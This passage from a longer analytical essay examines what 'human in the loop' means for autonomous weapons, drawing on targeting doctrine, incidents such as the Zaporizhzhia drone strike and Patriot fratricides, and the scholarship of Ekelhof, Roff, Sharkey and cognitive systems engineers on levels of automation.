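He also has a commercial interest in the technology, but his account is not purely promotional. He said that the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had kept the military from ever using the system more widely. According to Glavcom, he added that officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the ban. An officer from a drone regiment not involved in the test said that his unit always kept an operator in control.

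The test may not have been the first of its kind. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people autonomously in Libya, but nobody has confirmed that it killed anyone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better physical evidence, including the Nvidia computer and its recognition software. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, and a later New York Times investigation raised the death toll to three.

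Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. By that account, the software may have recognised the tanks correctly and the drone flown too low. The search calculation would not include such an accident, since it counts only objects that the software mistakes for targets. A limit on the situations in which autonomous weapons are used would have addressed it, since the ICRC's example of such a limit would keep them away from places where civilians are present.

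Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They did not select the three people who died, but that would also be true if a pilot had steered the drone at the tanks by hand and hit the same building. His argument is stronger if it concerns the tanks. If the operators told the drone to attack any propane tank it found at the station, the software made the final selection and the human was out of the loop. But if they loaded pictures of particular tanks before launch, they had already chosen the target.

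Either way, people sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. They chose a small area and a narrow target class, but both choices made harm to civilians likely. The software and any stored images on the recovered computer might show how specific the operators' instructions were, but the public accounts do not.

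## Which loop the human is in

A person chose to send a drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and software may have chosen the tank. Whether a human was in the loop depends on which choice the speaker means. A planned air strike by a large military involves many more choices, and most of the people who make them never handle a weapon.

### The decisions behind one strike

American forces plan attacks through the joint targeting cycle, which *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides into six phases. NATO follows essentially the same steps. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) explains how these steps work in practice. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, took part in targeting courses, observed exercises and spoke to more than 50 military practitioners.

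| Phase | What people decide | Who decides | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | What the campaign should achieve, which kinds of target to consider and how much risk to civilians to accept | Political leaders, then the commander of the joint force | Simulate the likely effects of a plan |
| 2. Target development | Which objects or people go on the target list, and in what order | Analysts, lawyers and planners advise; the commander approves | Sort video, label objects, suggest targets |
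| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon suits each target | Weapons specialists recommend | Calculate weapon effects and estimate harm to civilians |
| 4. Commander's decision | Which targets to attack, and which force will do it | The commander | Help match targets with available forces |
| 5. Planning and execution | Route, timing, aim point and release | The attacking unit, its superiors and the crew | Navigate, suggest when to release, guide the weapon |
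| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked, and whether to repeat it | Intelligence staff and the commander | Compare images from before and after |

The phases overlap, and the results of the last one feed back into the first.

Ekelhof argues that the real selection of a planned target happens in phase 2. Suppose a commander wants to cut an enemy army's fuel supply. Analysts study the whole fuel system, which can take months, to work out which refinery, depot or pipeline matters most. If they propose a depot, other staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the depot still supplies the army. Lawyers and planners consider whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's objectives and whether it would endanger civilians. A board of military, legal and political advisers discusses the depot, and the commander approves it, rejects it or puts it on hold.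 All this can happen before anyone has chosen a weapon.

In phase 5, the attacking unit follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The next table traces two attacks through these steps. In one, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a rainy, overcast night. Ekelhof describes this attack in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. In the other attack, a fighter pilot fires an AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that entered service in 1991, at an enemy aircraft.

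| Step | What someone must settle | Bombing the compound | Firing the AMRAAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Where a possible target is | The pilot flies towards coordinates that planners supplied | The fighter's radar detects an object |
| Fix | What it is, and its exact position | The pilot relies on the planners' identification, because cloud hides the compound | The pilot determines that the object is hostile |
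| Track | Whether it has moved or changed | Almost nothing, since the compound does not move | The fighter's radar follows the object |
| Target | Whether to attack, and how | Lawyers, planners and the commander settled this before take-off | The pilot decides to fire, within the commander's rules on using force |
| Engage | When to release the weapon, and how to steer it | A computer suggests the moment, the pilot presses the switch and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals | The pilot launches, and the missile searches with its own radar and homes in |
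| Assess | What the attack did | The pilot may see little, so others gather evidence | The pilot and others check whether the aircraft went down |

### Two loops in one missile shot

*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card for British defence AI projects, uses the AMRAAM to show how ambiguous the phrase is.

One loop includes the pilot. The radar detects an aircraft, the pilot judges that it is hostile and fires, and the radar then shows whether the aircraft is still there, which gives the pilot a reason to fire again or turn away. Another loop runs entirely inside the missile. The missile flies to a chosen region of the sky, switches on its radar and locates the target. It then calculates an intercept course, steers and measures again, repeating these steps without help from the pilot until it arrives.

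The statement that an AMRAAM attack has a human in the loop is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies which loop they mean, because a human is in the loop for the launch but not for the homing.

Most definitions of autonomous weapons partly solve this problem because, as Sari (2026) notes, they refer specifically to selecting and engaging targets. By that standard, the AMRAAM pilot is in the loop if the missile finds the aircraft the pilot chose. But officials who promise to keep a human in the loop often don't say which decision the human will make. It could be selecting the target, pressing the switch or ordering the campaign.

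The training card lists further positions, including "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, and warns that the meaning of all these terms depends on how much the speaker includes in the loop. The 2022 version of American nuclear policy, which the card quotes, is more specific. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the information that reaches the president, though officials still have to decide which actions are critical.

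Naming the loop also helps to locate a mistake. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past a pair of US Army helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. One of the missiles, an AMRAAM, hit the helicopter the pilot had chosen, so the mistake lay in the loop with a human in it. In 2003, by contrast, a Patriot battery fired at a false track, and the interceptor's own search led it to an American jet that nobody had chosen.

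### Ekelhof's case for looking earlier

Debates about autonomous weapons usually focus on the moment of firing. Ekelhof argues that people exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they set objectives, choose targets, estimate harm to civilians and write the rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force.

Her F-16 pilot decides surprisingly little. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point, a recommended weapon, a weather forecast and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. If that estimate is low, headquarters may let the pilot strike without calling for permission. During the flight, the pilot gathers no intelligence about the compound and does no legal analysis. When the aircraft comes within range, the computer suggests a moment to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch.

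Article 36 has argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding the situation, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof thinks a well-briefed pilot might meet the standard, since they are releasing a familiar weapon at a known target. But she considers the pilot the wrong person to focus on. She would ask whether the military organisation controls the critical decisions, an arrangement she calls "distributed control".

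The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 supports her. An American bomber hit the building with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The CIA had proposed an attack on a Yugoslav military supply agency but had put the agency in the wrong place on the map. The bombs hit the coordinates the planners had chosen, and the crew had no reason to doubt those coordinates, so closer attention from the crew would probably not have saved the embassy.

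When many people share a decision, several of them have a chance to catch such an error, provided that they check different evidence. If four reviewers independently catch half of all wrong targets, the share that gets past all of them is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

or about 6 per cent. If they all consult the same faulty map, an error that escapes one reviewer will probably escape the other three, and the share could be close to half.

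Ekelhof's argument also makes a human at the trigger less reassuring. Software that chooses which video to show, or labels a vehicle as hostile, can influence which targets reach the commander's list. In 2018 she reported that American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video from drones, and that those who watched it spent 80 per cent of their time on routine work such as counting objects and filling in spreadsheets. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. Definitions of autonomous weapons did not cover the project's software because it did not fire anything, but Ekelhof thinks such software could affect targeting more than an autonomous weapon does. Her concern is more pressing under the revised US targeting doctrine of 2026, in which AI is expected to initiate actions.

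Ekelhof's account covers only how Western forces plan attacks when they have time, and it relies heavily on people who do that work. One of them, a Pentagon intelligence specialist, estimated that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, but may have overstated the share done by their own profession. Ekelhof also reports that NATO members have run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting a campaign. Staff who have to find new targets in a hurry may not examine each one as carefully.

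She also leaves out self-defence, because nobody goes through an elaborate targeting process before shooting down an incoming missile. Her argument therefore applies least to guns like Phalanx.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brought this approach into the diplomatic debate with *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), which sets out the human role at three levels of command. At the strategic level, political leaders decide whether to use force and for what purpose. At the operational level, commanders turn that purpose into a campaign and a list of targets, and at the tactical level, units carry out the attacks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli emphasise that decisions at one level influence those at the others. They also note that most participants in the debate want human control to mean more than the chance to abort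 an attack at the last moment. UNIDIR then ran exercises in which 198 experts from 75 countries considered what autonomy would mean at various steps of the targeting cycle.

### Roff and the empty hangar

Heather Roff, a researcher who compiled a database of 284 weapon systems, would rather drop the concept of the loop. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports her view that it may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems".

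Roff refers to what the British Ministry of Defence calls the empty hangar problem. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an autonomous aircraft has gone to war on its own initiative. A person will always decide whether to use these weapons, so there will always be a human somewhere in the system. In Roff's view, thinking about humans in some loop avoids the real difficulties. For example, knowing that an officer ordered the aircraft to take off does not help anyone judge whether its software can tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

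Roff developed the point in *Magnifying human confusion*, a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law written after a 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons. She writes that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon, because even a stone from a sling is beyond the thrower's control once released. For her, human control consists of the rules and processes by which people authorise, delegate and restrict force. She criticises those who prefer an older weapon, such as an unguided mortar, merely because someone pulls a trigger, even when it would do more harm than a more accurate system.

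The mortar example is a good reason not to assume that an attack is humane because a human fired the weapon. But accuracy is not a sufficient argument for autonomous weapons either. Roff warns against assuming that they will be as accurate as existing guided weapons, since autonomy and precision are different properties. For example, a weapon can choose the wrong building and then strike within a metre of its aim point.

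### If every human counts

In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher rightly note that a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", because someone has to program it and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. Defenders of autonomous weapons can offer this as reassurance, but if those people were enough to put a human in the loop, every weapon would have one. A mine would qualify because a sailor laid it, and Harpy would qualify because a soldier launched it, much as its manufacturer suggested in 2015. A government could then promise to keep a human in the loop without giving up any weapon.

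Neither Ekelhof nor Roff makes this mistake. Ekelhof warns that software in the targeting process could lead to an unacceptable loss of human control. Roff told Conn that a commander has a moral obligation to take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians "in each attack", and that the weapon cannot do this for the commander. Her test therefore requires more than a human being involved somewhere.

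The law of armed conflict also sets duties for individual attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These duties continue after the commander approves the target in phase 4. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of its rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined.

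Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, makes a careful case for earlier control. He concludes that in many situations militaries may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that people make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon, given the conditions at the time. The last condition is especially important because circumstances can change after a commander approves a weapon's use. If a commander approved a search of a valley in March, when it was empty, someone would need to decide again in April if it had filled with refugees.

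Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) raise a similar problem for the Dutch government's "wider loop", which counts the human decisions made before a weapon's activation. They call this approach "deeply problematic" if it leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards, especially among civilians. They also reject a single strict rule for every weapon, because milder control may be enough for defences against rockets and missiles.

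The law does not require someone to be able to stop every weapon until impact. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the treaty requires only feasible precautions. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunners' information has little time to go out of date. The limits people set at launch matter much more for a weapon that searches for hours.

### A building and a missile launcher

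The importance of earlier decisions depends on the attack. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* takes a similar view and offers scenarios to help governments discuss how the law would apply in particular circumstances.

Analysts, lawyers and a commander had all considered the particular compound that the F-16 pilot bombed, so Ekelhof is right that people exercised a good deal of judgment before take-off. Sending a cruise missile to the same coordinates would have preserved nearly all of that judgment. Anyone who looks only at the trigger would have to say that the F-16 attack involved more human control than a missile strike, because a pilot who could not see the compound pressed a switch.

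But the earlier judgment may be out of date by the time of the strike. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have started to return. Neither a pilot above the clouds nor a cruise missile would detect the change. Someone at headquarters with a current view of the building could notice it and call off the strike, if the message could still reach the pilot or the missile.

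Now suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher that nobody knew about yesterday and that may drive away in 15 minutes. Militaries call an attack on such a target dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting, which allows time for a plan. Commanders may have decided weeks ago that launchers are a priority, and lawyers may have approved rules for attacking them, but none of them has considered this launcher or the houses beside it.

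Someone still has to establish that the object is a launcher. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) says that dynamic targeting is the only kind in which identification always belongs in phase 5, specifically in the "fix" step. If a pilot sees the launcher, checks its surroundings and fires, a person has judged the particular attack, although much later than in the strike on the compound. Even then, the controller may be better informed than the pilot and have made the important judgment. Ekelhof found that controllers may give a crew as little information as possible to save time, so the crew may not know what type of target it is attacking.

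If a weapon searches the area and identifies the launcher by itself, nobody has judged that attack, even though the same commanders and lawyers did the same work beforehand.

| Attack | Did people direct the campaign? | Did a person choose this particular target? | Did a person release the weapon at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 bombs the approved compound | Yes | Yes, the commander | Yes, the pilot |
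| Cruise missile hits the same compound | Yes | Yes, the commander | Yes, the launch crew |
| Pilot identifies and attacks the launcher | Yes | Yes, the pilot | Yes, the pilot |
| Weapon searches an area and finds the launcher | Yes | No | No, the crew released it to search |

The answer to the first question is yes for all of these attacks, so it cannot distinguish between them. Whether a human chose the particular target does distinguish them, and that choice is the decision the loop categories are supposed to describe. By this test, Ekelhof's planners chose the compound but not a launcher they had never heard of. A "yes" in that column does not mean the decision was careful, since a commander can approve a list of buildings as mechanically as an analyst can click through a queue.

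Even a target that stays still may require a decision shortly before the attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against associating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Its example is a bridge that an army wants to destroy at a particular moment to trap enemy troops. If the troops arrive early, the bridge may need to be attacked immediately.

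Traffic on a bridge can also change faster than the plan to attack it. In April 1999, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with a bomb that a crew member could steer using video from its nose. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the crew member saw it too late to turn the bomb away. The attack killed at least ten people. The planners had chosen the bridge and the crew had aimed at it, but no one had decided to attack a train.

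## The case against ranking systems by level of autonomy

The three loop categories form a short scale from "in" to "on" to "out", with the person doing less and the machine doing more at each step. Ekelhof and Roff think people who use this scale look at the wrong moment in an attack. Other critics object to any such scale because they think ranking machines by how much they do alone leads engineers to design them badly.

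Many of these critics work in cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named in the early 1980s. They study people and machines as one system, so they would judge an air defence battery by whether its crew, computer and radar together shoot down missiles and spare friendly aircraft.

An older approach treated people and machines as rivals for a fixed list of tasks. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now do better than people on many of its items. Cognitive systems engineers doubt that even an updated list would help much, because it would not show how a crew and a computer should exchange information or catch each other's mistakes.

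The critics gained official support in July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and judged them counterproductive. Planners had turned Sheridan's scale into roadmaps, with each level as a milestone for engineers to reach. The task force thought Sheridan had only meant to provide a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given time.

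The task force wanted designers to examine instead which functions people and computers perform at each level of command, how that division changes during a mission, and how improving a system in one respect can worsen it in another. For example, software that finds the best route for an expected mission may perform badly when something unexpected happens. The proposal had some influence, since Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented it to industry on behalf of the Pentagon's autonomy researchers.

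The task force thought the armed forces used too little autonomy, and it blamed this partly on talk of levels, which encouraged commanders to imagine machines acting without limits.

### Autonomy depends on the task and the setting

A thermostat runs a heating system for months without help, so it is autonomous at that task, but it would be no use as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) use this example in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* to argue that autonomy is not a property of a machine by itself.

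They also separate two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability justifies is over-trust, and giving it less is under-reliance. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because an error could have had such serious consequences.

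The loop categories measure only how self-directed a weapon is. At its third setting, the ship's gun is as self-directed beside a busy airport as it is over empty sea, and the human is out of the loop in both places. But the gun is much less able to pick out the right targets near the airport. A crew can also give the gun too little autonomy, by insisting on approving each shot against 20 missiles when the gun could handle them well on its own.

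This objection defeats any claim that a weapon is "highly autonomous" if the speaker doesn't name a task and a setting. It is weaker against the loop categories, which were never meant to measure a machine's skill. The categories become a problem when an official offers "a human in the loop" as proof that a weapon is safe.

### Changing one job changes the others

Cognitive systems engineers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Suppose a computer starts to identify aircraft for a radar operator. Her new job is to judge whether the computer is right, so besides knowing how aircraft fly, she needs to know how the software fails.

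Adding a human step can change the work just as much. When commanders put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003, an ordinary order to prepare them also became approval to fire. The officer who gave the order apparently did not realise this.

The objection is sound for identification and target selection, which are what people in the weapons debate care about. Some other substitutions are close to harmless, such as when a computer takes over a sailor's job of counting the shells left in a gun.

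Critics of levels argue that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. This argument is not decisive, because leading supporters of levels agree with it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The two sides disagree about whether knowing the level helps predict the change.

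### One system, several levels

A weapon can steer itself, suggest targets and wait for approval to fire, all at the same time. The Defense Science Board's task force concluded that a system can therefore be at more than one level of autonomy at any stage of a mission.

Several airlines started with a simple ranking of cockpit automation, according to an American aviation working group cited by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Pilots could combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different ways, and no single ranking fitted every combination. So the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

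Parasuraman and colleagues had already offered a partial answer in 2000 by dividing automation into four stages of information processing, each with its own level. The table applies these stages to an air defence battery with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode.

| Stage | Task in the battery | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect and track objects | Computer | Computer |
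| Analysing information | Classify a track as a missile or an aircraft | Computer | Computer |
| Selecting a decision | Decide whether to engage | Computer proposes, operator approves | Computer decides, operator can veto |
| Implementing the action | Launch and guide the interceptor | Computer | Computer |

Switching modes moves the human from in the loop to on the loop but changes only the decision stage. The operator relies on the computer's classification in both modes.

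Once each stage has its own level, engineers often cannot say which of two systems is more automated overall. Suppose they rate each stage low, medium or high and compare two designs picked at random. At a given stage, the first design is no more automated than the second in six of the nine possible pairings, or two-thirds. The chance that this holds at all four stages is

(2/3)⁴ = 16/81

The chance is the same with the designs reversed, and both statements are true only if the designs are identical, which has a chance of 1/81. The chance that the two designs can be ranked consistently, counting ties, is therefore

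16/81 + 16/81 − 1/81 = 31/81

or about 38 per cent. In the other 62 per cent of cases, each design is more automated than the other at some stage, and the ranking depends on which stage matters more. Real designs are not random. Engineers who automate a decision have usually automated the sensing first, so conflicts are probably less common than this.

The loop categories avoid much of the problem because they mainly concern the decision stage. But even they do not form a perfectly consistent ranking. A pilot in the loop may only be able to choose a target, while a sailor on the loop may only be able to stop an attack on one. Which of them has more control depends on whether choosing the target or being able to stop the attack matters more in that case.

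Jamieson and Skraaning see a drawback in adding more stages and scales. Researchers who describe every system in enough detail may end up with a separate account of each one and no general predictions to offer designers.

### More autonomy and more people

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that increasing autonomy requires different human expertise, but "not always fewer humans". One reason is that people use any improvement to do more work, or do it faster, until the system is at its limit again. Woods and Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems.

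American drones are the task force's main example. Planners expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 round-the-clock patrols, with sensors covering wider areas. It became common for 170 people to support one patrol, enough to fill about 40 posts continuously if each person works a 40-hour week. The volume of data from the Predator drone also increased the number of analysts needed to sort it by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

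These figures are good evidence that an aircraft without a pilot on board can need many people, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because crews flew the Predator by remote control. The task force thought more autonomy could save labour. It attributed 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs to having people control take-off and landing. It also believed existing software could let one part-time operator run several small drones, when a single drone often occupied two people.

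Autonomy can therefore reduce the number of people needed, which the critics do not deny, but they argue that the people who remain have harder jobs. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, reject the belief that automation reduces the need for training, since operators must also monitor the automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revives Bainbridge's similar argument about unskilled supervisors.

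Taking the human out of the loop moves much of this work to other people at other times. Nobody supervised a CAPTOR mine, but planners had to choose the minefield and warn allied submarines about it.

### One air defence crew, two designs

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose a way to design machines without ranking them. They start from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other. In one example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to get around safely, and the dog relies on the person to know where to go.

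Their method has three requirements. Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's status and the task. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

Suppose a crew runs a battery in automatic mode and can veto a launch. The computer misclassifies a returning friendly jet as a ballistic missile and will fire in 30 seconds. The table compares two designs for the crew's station. The radar, software, interceptors and crew are the same in both.

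| Requirement | Poor design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The screen shows an icon marked "missile" | The screen also shows the track's speed, height and path, and a second radar's identification |
| Predictability | The mode is hidden in a menu, and nothing warns of a launch | Every screen shows the mode and a countdown for each target |
| Directability | One button shuts down the whole battery | The operator can hold fire on one track while the battery engages others |

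With the poor design, the operator has no particular reason to doubt the icon, and even if she does, she can save the jet only by leaving the base undefended. With the better design, she sees within ten seconds that the object is flying level at 250 metres a second, whereas a ballistic missile would be falling much faster. She holds fire on that track, and the battery stays ready for real missiles.

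The requirements also apply to information the operator gives the computer. If a controller phones to say that four jets are returning through the southern corridor, the operator of the poor design can only try to remember it. The better design lets her enter the corridor into the computer, which then prompts her before firing at anything there.

The operator is on the loop in both designs. Switching the poor design to semi-automatic mode would put her in the loop, but she would see the same icon and would probably press "Confirm". The jet is safer with the better design in automatic mode than with the poor one in semi-automatic mode.

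Johnson and colleagues' method shows the difference. Designers list each part of a task, then rate how well one party can perform it and how much another could help. For identifying tracks, the computer in both designs would get yellow, which for a performer means less than perfectly reliable. The operator of the better design would also get yellow, which for a helper means she can make the result more reliable. The operator of the poor design would get red, because she has no evidence of her own to contribute.

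The poor design is an exaggeration, but it shares some faults with the Patriot system of 2003. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) uses Patriot's friendly-fire incidents to illustrate the harm the myths can do.

Coactive design has its own weaknesses as a guide to weapons. Johnson and colleagues do not say how much observability is enough, and they warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. They tried their approach in a contest among 26 teams running simulated disaster-relief robots, but the teams differed in many ways besides their design method, so the contest was not a controlled test of it. The robots also did not face an enemy. If a battery predictably holds fire on anything in the southern corridor, an enemy who learns the rule can send a missile through that corridor.

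Closer teamwork does not always help, either. In the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and the computer performed significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. This result also counts against the expectation that performance rises or falls steadily from one level of automation to the next.

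### The evidence for keeping levels

Endsley defended the concept of levels of automation in a 2018 paper, describing it in the title as "a key aspect of autonomy design". In her view, designers also need a broader model, but they still have to decide how much of each function to automate. Her scheme in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* includes that choice, along with which functions to automate and when.

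She also thinks levels help predict how people will perform. According to what she calls the automation conundrum, the more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice critical information and take over when needed.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute the evidence for such predictions. The best-known support comes from 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled in 2014, only four of which used anyone other than students. In those four, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was positive in one, negative in another and zero in two. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that researchers should consider dropping levels altogether. They reject the defence that the theory is still in its infancy, since by their count it is 65 years old.

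Their figures weaken the claim that automation reliably improves professionals' routine work, but they provide much less evidence about the conundrum. Only one of the four experiments has a result for how well people performed the main task after the automation failed, and it showed no relationship with the degree of automation. One null result cannot establish that professionals are immune to the problem. It would be safer to treat Endsley's prediction as a plausible warning and test it on the crews who will use the weapon.

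Sheridan, who co-authored the ten-level scale, shares some of the critics' doubts on this point. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expects designers to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

### Categories for people who do not design weapons

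Designers can do without levels more easily than lawyers or diplomats can do without categories. An official has to give a yes or no answer on whether a weapon needs senior review. States negotiating a treaty need a boundary they can all apply to the same weapon. If a treaty required "sufficient observability", they would probably argue over whether each operator's screen met the requirement.

Many consumers are confused about what their cars can do, so *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* proposes telling them simply that they are either "driving" or "riding". These two words would be of little use to an engineer, but a person can learn from them whether she has to watch the road. The term "on the loop" can help a sailor in the same way, if it makes clear that the gun will fire unless she stops it.

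The task force objected to using levels of autonomy as a plan for developing technology. Its advice does not rule out Directive 3000.09's use of categories to determine who must approve a weapon.

But officials can still give the categories too much weight. Suppose a company wants to sell the battery's software for an attack drone, which the exemption for local defence doesn't cover. If the drone had the better crew station and gave its operators a veto, three senior officials would have to approve it. The company could avoid that review by choosing the poor station and adding a "Confirm" button, provided the drone had no automatic mode.

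The directive's rules on clear interfaces and feedback apply to both versions, so the Pentagon does not rely on the categories alone.

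## Finer scales and several separate measures

Some writers would still sort weapons by the role of the human but replace the three loop categories with something more detailed. Three weapons make a fair test of what the extra detail adds: the ship's gun at its second setting, with a sailor at the stop button; Harpy, the radar-hunting drone; and the small attack drone whose pilot marks a truck shortly before jamming cuts the link.

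The human is on the loop for the gun, out of the loop for Harpy and in the loop for the drone. A finer scheme is worth using if people can learn more about these weapons from it than from the three labels.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, adapted a five-level scale from research on supervisory control. As chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), he offered it to diplomats at the CCW talks in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018).

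Sharkey draws on psychology to judge each level by whether it leaves a person room to deliberate. People do some of their reasoning automatically, as when they return a tennis ball, and some of it slowly and deliberately. Deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning still works under those conditions, but people relying on it suppress doubt, favour whatever a computer has just suggested and ignore evidence that isn't in view. They might take a man firing a rifle for a fighter, for example, because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf among his goats.

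| Level | Who does what | Loop category | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | In | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | In | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | On | Unacceptable |
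| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Out | Unacceptable |

Sharkey accepts some "in the loop" arrangements and rejects others. An analyst who clicks to confirm a truck that software has marked as hostile is in the loop, but Sharkey would still reject the arrangement. The distinction between choosing a target and confirming one is the most useful thing his scale adds.

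The evidence gives more reason to worry about both levels 2 and 3 than to put the limit between them. Sharkey cites Mary Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles. If he means the experiment with engineering students, the students picked from a ranked list, which is closer to level 2, and did not have to judge the target. Sharkey warns that a ranked list can tempt people to take the top entry. But a company could move its software from level 3 to level 2 by displaying two targets instead of one, and the analyst might deliberate no more than before.

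Sharkey objects to level 4 because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which he thinks undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. His example is the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in Iraq. It fits imperfectly, because the crew that hit one of them, a Tornado, had apparently decided to fire, and level 4 doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

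The ship's gun is at level 4 and Harpy at level 5, so Sharkey's guidelines rule out both, with no exception for a crew that faces 20 missiles and cannot consider each one. The drone looks like level 1, because the pilot thought about the truck and then attacked it. However, Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control include the ability to react to changes and "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack", and the pilot loses both when the link fails. Read literally, the conditions exclude this drone and every artillery shell, which is far more than the law of armed conflict requires.

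### The same levels with conditions attached

Sixteen months later, ICRAC published *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, in which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's five levels with small changes but let the required level vary with the mission and the surroundings. They wanted to specify what "meaningful human control", a proposed legal standard, requires.

They would write the requirement as a set of if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, a rule might depend on whether the mission is defensive, whether civilians are present and whether the weapon loiters. The "then" part states the level of human control required.

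Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should choose the target by default, as at levels 1 and 2. States could agree exceptions for specific weapons and uses. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people selected during planning, since the operator would only need to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. It might also be enough on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. Level 4 might be enough for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx, but they would never accept level 5. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour would all be reasons for more human control.

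The ship's gun passes under these rules as long as it defends the ship. Harpy fails because it operates at level 5, and its loitering also counts against it. A version that sent pictures to an operator and waited for her to choose a target could pass. The drone passes at level 1 if it breaks off its attack when it loses the truck. If its designers let it pick another truck, it moves to level 5 for that attack.

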